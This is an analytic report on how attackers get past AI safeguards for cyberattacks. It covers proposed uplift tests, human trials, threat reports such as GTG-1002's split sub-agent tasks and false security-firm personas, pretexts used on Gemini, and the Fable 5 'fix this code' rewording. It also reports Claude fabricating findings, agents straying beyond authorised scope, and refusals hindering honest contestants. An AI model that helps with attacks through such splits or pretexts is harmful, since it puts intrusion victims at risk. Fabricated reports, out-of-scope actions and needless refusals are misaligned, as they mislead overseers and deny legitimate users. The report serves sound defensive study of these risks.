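A decisive test would have models develop exploits from start to finish, with a grader that runs each result. *ExploitGym* (2026) could supply the tasks. GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of its flaws and Mythos Preview somewhat more, while several other models managed fewer than 15, so the tasks separate strong models from weak ones. Tasks that a model accepts whole would need to be removed first, because they can't show what splitting recovers, and GPT-5.4 refused only 36 times in the original test. The new test should also switch on the usual security protections and include flaws that became public after the models' training, since a model may have read about the older ones.

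Every task would then go through the same set of conditions, with equal time, money and software tools:

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The best open-weight model alone, refusals removed | What the attacker can already do |
| The guarded model, with the whole task | Whether the safeguards refuse it |
| The same model with its safeguards off | What the safeguards are protecting |
| The open-weight model with split help from the guarded model | What the attacker gains |
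| The open-weight model with split help from the fallback model | Whether the newest model adds anything to an older one |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would suit this design because they are the same model with and without cyber safeguards. The test should use the classifiers and fallback that customers encounter, not a prompt that imitates them. It should also record whether each failure came from a refused part or from parts that didn't work together, because only the first kind of failure can be attributed to the safeguards.

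Suppose the open-weight model exploits 10% of the flaws alone, the strong model exploits 60% with its safeguards off, and split help raises the attacker's rate to 20%. The uplift is 10 points of the 50-point gap between the models, so the safeguards have blocked the other 40. If split help instead raised the rate to 55%, they would have blocked only 5. Reliably distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one takes about 200 tasks in each condition, more than four times as many as the Microsoft team had in either of its benchmarks.

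Few organisations could run this test, since it requires a frontier model without its safeguards. A developer could run it internally, or a government institute such as AISI could run it with the developer's cooperation. Either could publish the success rates and the stages at which attempts failed while keeping the split requests private. A second version should replace the open-weight model with people, because an attacker's skill may affect the result as much as the choice of model does.

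## Studies of people: the skill an attacker must bring

In most experiments on splitting, an AI model divides the task and puts the answers together. A person who does this by hand has to know what the parts of the task are. Someone who wants to build a robot but has never heard of a motor controller won't ask for one. This suggests that splitting may help only people who could do most of the work without it.

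The work takes at least four skills. Planning means knowing the parts of the job and their order. Checking means noticing when an answer is wrong. Integration means getting the parts to work together, and operation means using the result against a real target and handling whatever goes wrong. An attacker who lacks one of these may fail even with a good answer to every question, unless a model can supply the missing skill.

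### Trials with novices and experts

The most direct evidence comes from *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people exercises in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

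The exercises included three complete attacks. On the easiest, the completion rate was higher with access to AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. The differences were generally not statistically significant.

That doesn't rule out a useful effect on the easiest attack. If the participants were split evenly between two skill levels, each group in the comparison had about 39 people. In groups of that size, a rise from 30% to 48% (invented figures) would occur by chance about one time in ten even if AI made no difference. The result for the harder attacks is more convincing, because nearly everyone who used AI failed to complete them.

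Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave them some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. A safeguard that judges one request at a time can do little about this help, because beginners' questions about networks and tools are the ones there is least reason to block.

Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore tested models with safeguards, and we can't tell how many failures came from refusals and how many from the models' limits. A third group using the same models without safeguards would have separated the two causes.

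A smaller experiment found a clearer effect on one skill, reverse engineering. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 24 novices and 24 experts each analyse two small programs, one with AI help and one without. The researchers graded the participants' written explanations and divided each score by the minutes taken. AI raised the novices' rate by about 98%, to the experts' level, but the experts gained almost nothing. Some experts lost time to vulnerabilities the AI had made up. The models dated from 2024 and each program had fewer than 500 lines of code, so the study is good evidence about how AI affects people's understanding of small programs, but weak evidence about attacks on large ones.

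*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to a real intrusion. Forty people, in 20 pairs matched mainly on their experience of penetration testing, spent eight hours attacking a simulated network whose internal machines couldn't be reached directly from outside. One member of each pair could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model chosen partly because it seldom interrupts such work on safety grounds. The people with AI produced more valid findings and got into more of the network, though someone without it got the highest individual score. The group with AI also strayed much more often onto machines outside the authorised scope.

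Results from two hacking contests are consistent with the RAND trial, but neither contest assigned AI at random. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a report by Hack The Box, which sells security training, compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall but 1.69 times as high among the top 5%, so weaker teams seem to have gained more. However, teams that had built a working AI agent may have been more capable to begin with.

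*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports on 41 participants in a 24-hour contest. Of those with little security knowledge but plenty of AI experience, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. However, the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so these people weren't really beginners.

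The evidence is thin. The three controlled studies involved 245 people in total, and none was designed to test splitting. Some of the remaining literature is even thinner. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), for example, follows a single student.

### The same exercises a few months later

RAND's result was also soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The test reflects AI capabilities as of April 2026. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process hung.

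Nobody had to split the work into ordinary coding requests, either. The models were publicly available, and whatever safeguards they had didn't stop them from completing the attacks. That may be because the challenges were contest exercises, which there is some reason to treat as harmless.

Better models explain part of the change, and so does the way people used them. The trial's participants had chatbots, which suggest a command and wait for a person to run it, whereas an agent runs the command itself, reads any error and tries again. Tang and colleagues compared the two approaches directly by running agents on the same models their participants were using. The best agent would have come second among the human teams, after running for about four hours at a cost of under $100.

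People added little of their own in that contest. Most often, they pasted in the whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. When it suggested a command, they typically replied with the output 23 seconds later, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. Some of the weakest teams kept asking for a solution to the same challenge, and this worked less often than novices' other attempts.

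### Which skills models now supply

Planning used to be the main obstacle for beginners. One contestant in Tang and colleagues' study, who had no experience in any area the contest covered, said the greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask. Agents have largely removed that obstacle for tasks they will accept as a single request. When Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to look for flaws, they essentially asked it to find a vulnerability in the program. The model itself ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one.

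Models also do much of the checking. In the same project, another run of the model reviewed each bug report and discarded trivial ones. Professional reviewers then gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. The reviewers were still useful. In curl, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview's one genuine find came with four false positives.

Integration has improved most recently. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke through it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show the abilities those safeguards have to keep from attackers.

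Few models are that capable on their own. The consultancy Booz Allen's report *The Offensive Frontier* found that only one of 18 models could carry out a full intrusion, though many could do parts of one. But the software around a model, or harness, can make up for some of what it lacks by giving it tools and memory and helping it recover from failures. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, a harness closed a 67-point gap, letting the weaker model rival Mythos.

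We know least about the skill needed to run an attack. Sperisen and colleagues warn that their exercises had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, the model did most of the work, but human operators still made a few decisions. An attacker also has to choose victims and profit from the access, and none of these tests measured either skill.

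How much skill a person must bring depends on the model. When Yu and colleagues let DeepSeek's model attack their network alone, it didn't gain a foothold on any internal machine, although some of the people directing the same model obtained findings there. GPT-6 Astra needed no direction on AISI's network. This comparison is rough because the two networks differ and Yu and colleagues report only one unaided run.

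An attacker who splits the job loses much of this help. An agent given the whole job can plan it and fit the pieces together, but a model that receives separate questions can't, so the attacker has to do that work himself or find another model for it. Refusing the whole job therefore makes an attack harder, even if every part remains available, and can raise the skill required from almost none back to a good deal.

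### Four combinations of attacker and model

Whether a request-level safeguard changes the outcome depends on the attacker's skill and on whether the model he uses has safeguards at all.

| | Guarded model | Unguarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled attacker | The model refuses the whole job and he can't divide it himself. The safeguard makes the most difference here. | He gets as far as the model can take him. The safeguard makes no difference. |
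| Skilled attacker | He can divide the job and use the answers. The safeguard costs him time and may withhold the specialised parts. | The model saves him labour and may extend what he can do. The safeguard makes no difference. |

Refusing unskilled attackers has become more useful as models have improved. In 2025, a refusal probably made little difference to most of them, because nearly all of RAND's novices failed the harder attacks even with help. An agent can now complete those attacks from a simple instruction, so a refusal may determine whether a beginner succeeds.

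Beginners are also the most likely to ask outright for what they want. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 91% of the errors caused by safeguards occurred in the logs of people with little AI experience. One of them had asked for a target's social security number. These people were all legitimate contestants, so refusals may hinder honest beginners the most.

Skilled attackers need less help than others, but AI can still speed up their work. In Hack The Box's data, the top 5% of teams gained less from AI than other teams in the number of challenges they solved, but those using it finished each challenge about four times as fast. A criminal who works four times as fast can attack more companies, or reach them before they have installed a patch. If splitting the work into ordinary requests preserves even some of that speed, it could be worth the effort.

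Unskilled attackers have long used malicious code written by better programmers. Similarly, one skilled person could write a harness that divides jobs and assembles the answers, and many others could use it without understanding how it works. The protection in the upper left of the table therefore depends on such software being hard to get or unreliable. The Microsoft team's results with small models suggest that such a harness would still have been unreliable in 2026 for real software flaws.

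### Open-weight models as an alternative to splitting

An attacker may not bother to split a task if another model will do it whole. In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, sent 1,849 misuse prompts to six models. The leading open-weight model gave violating answers to 44% of them, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two stayed under 1% (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*).

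An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. This measures a model's willingness to help more than its ability, since a specific answer can still contain code that fails. The 44% figure probably understates how willing an open-weight model can be, because users can remove its refusals. The prompts used 20 tactics for winning a model's cooperation, so the closed models' low rates show resistance to jailbreaks. But each prompt was a single message, so the test didn't measure splitting.

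Scale AI also grades answers by what the user would still have to supply. A user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target. If an open-weight model complies but gives a beginner only an explanation, he still has much to do before he can carry out an attack.

How much an attacker can gain by splitting tasks depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and for some work they no longer lag. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, working alone, on the two programs from the reverse-engineering study. On both programs, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best human analysts, out of a possible seven. An attacker with K3 would gain nothing by splitting tasks like these.

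By contrast, splitting could have helped a lot with browser exploits, because K3 was far behind on ExploitBench. But that gain was hard to get, since an attacker had to know enough about exploits to ask for the right parts and join them. K3.1 Pro's much higher scores on Moonshot's own test suggest that the gap in browser exploitation has since narrowed.

Comparing models alone may also exaggerate the gap between open-weight and closed models. Doria and colleagues found that open-weight models improved substantially when they received the whole decompiled program at once instead of fetching it piece by piece, while the leading closed models didn't change significantly. So part of the open models' weakness was in navigating the program, which better software can help with. Booz Allen hasn't tested open-weight models with optimised harnesses, but The Next Web reports that the company suspects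 fully capable combinations already exist.

A safeguard may delay unskilled attackers only briefly. K3 completed The Last Ones once, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. Refusals by the closed models may therefore have delayed attacks on weakly defended networks by little more than three months. No comparable result exists yet for Zero Energy, so the strongest closed models may still have abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere.

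A hosting company can sometimes control how an open-weight model is used. The largest models need expensive hardware, and Doria and colleagues ran theirs through a host, Together AI. Many unskilled attackers would probably have to do the same, and the host could then refuse to serve them or report them, even though the model's developer could not.

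## Case reports: the espionage campaign of September 2025 and similar misuse

Experiments can show whether splitting works, but evidence about what real attackers do comes mainly from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to MITRE's catalogue entry for the campaign, the operators' methods for getting past Claude's safeguards included crafted prompts, false identities and dividing attacks into separate tasks.

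### What the attackers did

The main source is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

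A person started each operation by entering a target. Claude Code then surveyed the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People approved moving from surveying a system to attacking it, using stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of what data to take.

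Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but it didn't publish the calculation. In one of the two examples it timed, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and people for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and people for 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore did only about 3% to 5% of the work by time in these examples, so the overall estimate must measure something else or include other human work. Neither figure measures importance, since a few minutes spent choosing a target can matter more than the hours of work that follow.

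Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Splitting or a false identity

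The attackers built a framework in which Claude broke each attack into separate technical tasks and passed them to other instances of Claude, called sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation and didn't reveal the wider malicious purpose to the sub-agent. Because Claude did the planning, the group didn't need a second, unguarded model for it, unlike the attackers in most experiments on splitting.

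But the operators also falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic wrote that "the key was role-play", although its report also emphasised how innocent the separate tasks looked. We can't tell from its account whether Claude complied because the work was split up or because it believed the false identity.

Splitting the work and telling a false story about defensive testing may have worked at different levels. A model that plans an attack on a company has to know something about the attack, so splitting can't have hidden everything from it. The story probably made the plan seem acceptable. A sub-agent with one narrow task may have needed no story, but Anthropic says the operators also used false personas when presenting the tasks, so the effects of the two methods are hard to separate even at that level.

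To find out, someone would have to give Claude the same tasks without the story, and then the whole attack with it. Anthropic hasn't published either comparison or said whether Claude refused earlier versions of the requests. The false identity seems important because some late stages of the work are hard to pass off as ordinary programming, however finely an attacker divides the job. One of these is signing in to a real company's systems with stolen credentials, which a claim that the company had agreed to a test would explain.

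The attackers may have divided the tasks for practical reasons rather than to get around refusals. Developers of agent systems routinely give sub-agents separate jobs, because several can work at once and each has less to keep track of. A company testing its own network with AI agents might divide the work in much the same way.

### Detection and the changes that followed

The sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers. Each task looked ordinary on its own, but at its peak the operation made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, which no person could have managed by hand. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

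By then the group had already broken into several targets. There was also evidence that it had handed lasting access to other teams, which banning its Claude accounts would not have removed. The detection is encouraging for efforts to monitor patterns of use, but it came too late to prevent the harm and depended on a signal that only a large automated operation produces.

Anthropic responded by improving its cyber classifiers and starting work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also began developing new ways to investigate large attacks spread over many systems.

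*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains why better classifiers might not be enough. The researchers studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 used 30 of the attack techniques in MITRE's catalogue, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 still got the maximum risk score of 100, which the researchers attributed to how it chained the techniques together with little human involvement. Anthropic designed the score, so it isn't independent evidence of how dangerous the group was. The technique counts are more useful here because they suggest that a list of GTG-1002's requests would not have made it stand out.

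By June 2026, Anthropic had added real-time blocking of prohibited requests on its most capable models. Guru and colleagues said the company was also developing ways to recognise long sequences of autonomous actions. The second measure is more relevant to a campaign like GTG-1002's.

### The dispute over the evidence

Almost everything the public knows about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic's reading of its own logs. The company's report named no victims and included no indicators of compromise (traces, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other defenders can look for in their own systems). According to CyberScoop, Kevin Beaumont, a Britain-based cybersecurity researcher, criticised this omission and said that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

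Others doubted particular claims. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered objections to the estimate of Claude's share of the work. SC Media noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how it traced the campaign to China and that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution. It also estimated that the attacks succeeded against roughly 10% to 17% of targets, which might mean that the targets had good defences or that the AI-driven approach had serious limits.

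The complaint about familiar techniques is the easiest to answer, because Anthropic had made the same point. It reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and that the group's custom work went into connecting them. An attack can be highly automated without using any new technique. But the use of familiar techniques does limit what we can conclude about misuse uplift. A well-funded state group could have paid people to run the same tools, and Anthropic didn't estimate how many of the intrusions the group would have managed without Claude.

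The lack of indicators is a more serious problem. Anthropic said it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of the account. None has published conclusive confirmation. MITRE's entry doesn't provide it either, because it cites the same source for every technique it lists.

Anthropic stood to gain from a story about its model's capabilities. But it also admitted that its safeguards had failed and that its model had made things up, which makes it more likely that the basic events took place. The attribution and the 80% to 90% figure depend much more on trusting Anthropic's judgement.

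Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, provided more evidence by giving indicators for several operations. One was a Russian espionage operation that reached its victims through compromised hotel internet services. Microsoft's threat researchers had described the same method in July. The match is evidence that Anthropic can recognise real operations in its logs, but it doesn't verify the earlier case.

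Anthropic also reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one case, Chinese-speaking operators had a lead agent divide surveying and post-intrusion work among many sub-agents. In another, a single French-speaking hacktivist tracked 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Publicly available software now provides much of the framework that GTG-1002 had to build. These cases show that attackers now commonly divide work among agents, but Anthropic didn't explain how these users got past refusals, so it's unclear whether they divide the work to evade safeguards.

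### Asking for parts after a refusal

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a clearer case of splitting. A Russian-speaking operator, apparently linked to criminal groups, wanted help with malicious software. ChatGPT refused direct requests, so the operator typically asked for building blocks instead and probably assembled them elsewhere. Experiments on splitting try to reproduce this sequence, except that here a person divided the task and assembled the pieces.

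The operator was experienced. Many of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging, which fits the view that splitting is most useful to people who could already do much of the work. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had provided anything the operator couldn't have got from public sources, but this doesn't show how much time the operator saved. OpenAI also couldn't verify what happened to the code after it left ChatGPT.

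Some of the parts went beyond everyday programming and involved extracting stored passwords or making software harder for security products to recognise. OpenAI described the outputs as "not inherently malicious", but the categories that Anthropic later published for Fable 5 prohibit evading defences. A stricter filter might therefore have caught some of these parts without access to the rest.

The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation that OpenAI named ScopeCreep. Its Russian-speaking developer used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the malware, then abandoned the account. Sun and colleagues' proof covers a similar situation, where a user's history is useless because the service can't tell which requests belong together. OpenAI detected the activity anyway and had the malware's public download page taken down.

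OpenAI credited its large-scale process for detecting cyber abuse but didn't say which signals had exposed the developer. The proof assumes that an attacker's requests look like everybody else's, but some of this developer's didn't. For instance, the developer asked for help changing antivirus settings. When the malware crashed, the developer pasted its code and error messages into ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI a view of the tools and servers behind the operation. Debugging requests can reveal much more than the question itself because the attacker has to show the model what is broken.

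Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a similar mistake by TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group. The group gave Gemini a script to work on that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

OpenAI didn't mention any refusal before the ScopeCreep developer began dividing the work, so the purpose may have been to hide the developer's identity. The motive is also unclear for a cluster of Korean-language accounts in the October edition. Each account focused on a different kind of work, and many of the requests could have come from ordinary software developers. The users may have been splitting a larger job to avoid suspicion, or they may have been a team whose members had different tasks.

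HONESTCUE, malware described in the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), itself sends Gemini a request, while running, for code that performs one part of its operation. Google judged that the request was unlikely to count as malicious without the context of the malware. The evidence is better than in most of the other cases because the requests are stored in the malware, where other researchers with a sample can read them. The threat was probably small, however, as Google thought one person or a small group was still testing the idea.

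### False pretexts and unguarded models

Google's reports contain more examples of attackers lying to Gemini than of attackers splitting up their requests. In one case from 2025, an attacker with links to China asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a compromised system. When Gemini declined, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest, got useful help and reused the story for other work. Members of TEMP.Zagros also met refusals and posed as students or writers of cybersecurity articles. Google Threat Intelligence Group pointed out that the contest questions would have been harmless if a real contestant had asked them.

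Google described similar behaviour in 2026. APT31, a group based in China, invented a scenario about security research to get help testing American targets. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group called UNC2814 that told a false story about examining network devices. Another China-based group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week for debugging and research, but Gemini didn't comply when the group tried to create capabilities that Google's policies forbid.

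Some attackers avoid the safeguards of commercial services by using open-weight models. In June 2025, Google found that APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, was using malware against Ukraine that got its commands from one such model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had reported the same malware, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. It was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

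Criminals still used models with safeguards when they could in principle have used something else. Sellers advertised a toolkit called Xanthorox as a custom AI that customers could run privately, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google concluded in February 2026 that attackers were struggling to develop their own models, but open-weight models have improved a great deal since then.

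### How often splitting appears

The table sorts nine cases from the three companies' reports by how the users got help and by whether the company mentioned an earlier refusal.

| Method | Refusal reported first | No refusal reported |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Russian-speaking operator | ScopeCreep, HONESTCUE |
| False pretext | Supposed contestant, TEMP.Zagros | APT31, UNC2814 |
| Both | None | GTG-1002 |
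| Open-weight model | None | PROMPTSTEAL |

Splitting appears in four of the nine cases and false pretexts in five, with GTG-1002 counted in both. Only one case clearly shows a user who asked for the whole task, was refused, and then asked for the parts. Nine cases are too few to show which method is more common among attackers, and the counts partly reflect what each company chose to describe. All four cases that involve only a pretext come from Google, while two of the three that involve only splitting come from OpenAI.

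OpenAI's general description of cyber misuse suggests that harmless-looking requests are more common than its named cases imply. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that the misuse it had observed "generally involved making otherwise innocuous requests" and probably using the results elsewhere. That description covers people who divided a task on purpose, but also people who only wanted help with ordinary programming, never met a refusal, and may not have been trying to defeat a safeguard.

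The larger collection of 832 accounts can't settle the question, because Guru and colleagues recorded what the users wanted, not how they got past refusals. It does show how selective such evidence can be. About 84% of the accounts were used to seek help with evading defences, which has few innocent uses. Someone who asked only for everyday code would have given Anthropic much less reason to investigate, so successful splitting is probably underrepresented among the banned accounts. False pretexts are easier to find because they appear in the request itself.

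The use of open-weight models is even harder for these companies to see. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had high confidence that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool. It inferred this from the style of the code and didn't believe Gemini was involved. Google therefore had no record of the requests and couldn't tell whether the criminals had split the task, lied or used a model that never refused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, in which case each company sees only part of it.

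Stolen accounts make the records less reliable too. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September report ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The requests appeared to come from the keys' owners, so anyone reviewing the history would have seen the attacker's requests mixed with those of legitimate customers. This is a problem for the monitoring methods that researchers have tested.

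In the cases it described that month, Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable or Mythos. The stronger safeguards may partly explain this. But Fable 5 had been available for less than three months by the end of the period, and Anthropic had selected its most notable cases rather than a typical sample. The cases also would not include a split task that succeeded without raising an alarm.

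## A release under test: the "fix this code" dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release because researchers at Amazon had gotten security help from the model by asking it to fix code. Threat reports about real attackers rarely show exactly what a safeguard let through, but the main facts of this case are public. People who largely agreed on what the model had done still disagreed about whether its safeguards had failed.

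### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff had by then spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of hacking help. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks and relied partly on monitoring to catch anyone who used them.

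Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was already using Mythos as a Glasswing partner. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that week and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

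The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls. It could no longer give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. The restriction applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

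Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. Fable 5 was offline. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had called commerce secretary Howard Lutnick after realising the order would have this effect, and Lutnick told him this was the goal. Herrera and Nolan described the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model.

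### What the researchers obtained

Amazon has said little in public. A spokesman told the Washington Examiner only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share those discussions. Outsiders have learned most of what they know about the report from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, which helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion.

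Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* contains her account. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it agreed when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several more manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the patches.

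A model can't repair a flaw without finding it, so by agreeing to the repair, Fable 5 did much of the review it had just refused. The tests matter too, because a test that passes once the patch is in place should fail on the original code, and the input that makes it fail may be most of a proof of concept. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the scripts could become proof-of-concept code after more work (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model itself had produced code demonstrating how someone could exploit the flaw.

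The proofs of concept seem to have worried Amazon most, according to several people familiar with its concerns (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*).

The episode only partly involved splitting. Finding, repairing and testing are separate jobs, and the researchers connected some of them themselves, but they got past the first refusal just by rewording the request. It is also an odd jailbreak, because fixing code is among the most ordinary things to ask of a coding assistant.

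### Was it a bypass?

Moussouris argued that nothing had gone wrong. In her view, repairing flaws, explaining the repairs and testing them is the most valuable help a model can give defenders. She also told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails". The two statements are compatible because the researchers wanted to get round a refusal but ended up making the same request an honest engineer would make.

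Anthropic's published rules allow the repair of simple flaws but put much of the search for them inside the safety margin. Anthropic called the finding a borderline case because the technique had reached routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked out of caution. The single exploit demonstration fits this description less well, because Anthropic also wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Fable 5 therefore probably did at least one thing that its safeguards were supposed to prevent.

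To test whether that helped an attacker, Anthropic gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. All eight models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could produce the exploit demonstration. These particular outputs therefore added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Kimi K2.7 is the most important comparison because it is an open-weight model, which no government order could withdraw.

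Anthropic had a lot at stake in this result. It had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares, and its best product was offline. But the government and Amazon also had the report and could repeat the comparison, so a false claim would have been risky.

More importantly, the retests can't show how much the new wording unlocked. They show that the flaws in the report were easy to find, so Fable 5 would have found them whether the wording had unlocked only simple code review or everything Mythos 5 can do. A test that could tell these apart would make the same request about code whose flaws Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. None of the parties seems to have published such a test. Moussouris's account suggests that the report couldn't settle the matter, since it discussed no new vulnerabilities in real software.

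### The government's reasons

The strongest public claim against Fable 5 appeared in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris described anything close to this. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Axios reported that the other five companies had called officials, which doesn't mean that each had found its own bypass.

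Officials still had reasons to worry that didn't depend on this claim. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so a gap in the safeguards could expose abilities that no other public model had. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as national security threats because they didn't exceed Mythos's level. On 12 June, the officials had a warning from a major investor in Anthropic about a product that had been on sale for three days. They couldn't know how much else the same approach might unlock, so asking for a pause while someone found out was defensible.

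They also believed that Anthropic wasn't taking the problem seriously. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Amodei of calling the jailbreak a minor risk and refusing to fix it. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's reporting that officials considered Amazon's findings sufficient proof and the controls a last resort.

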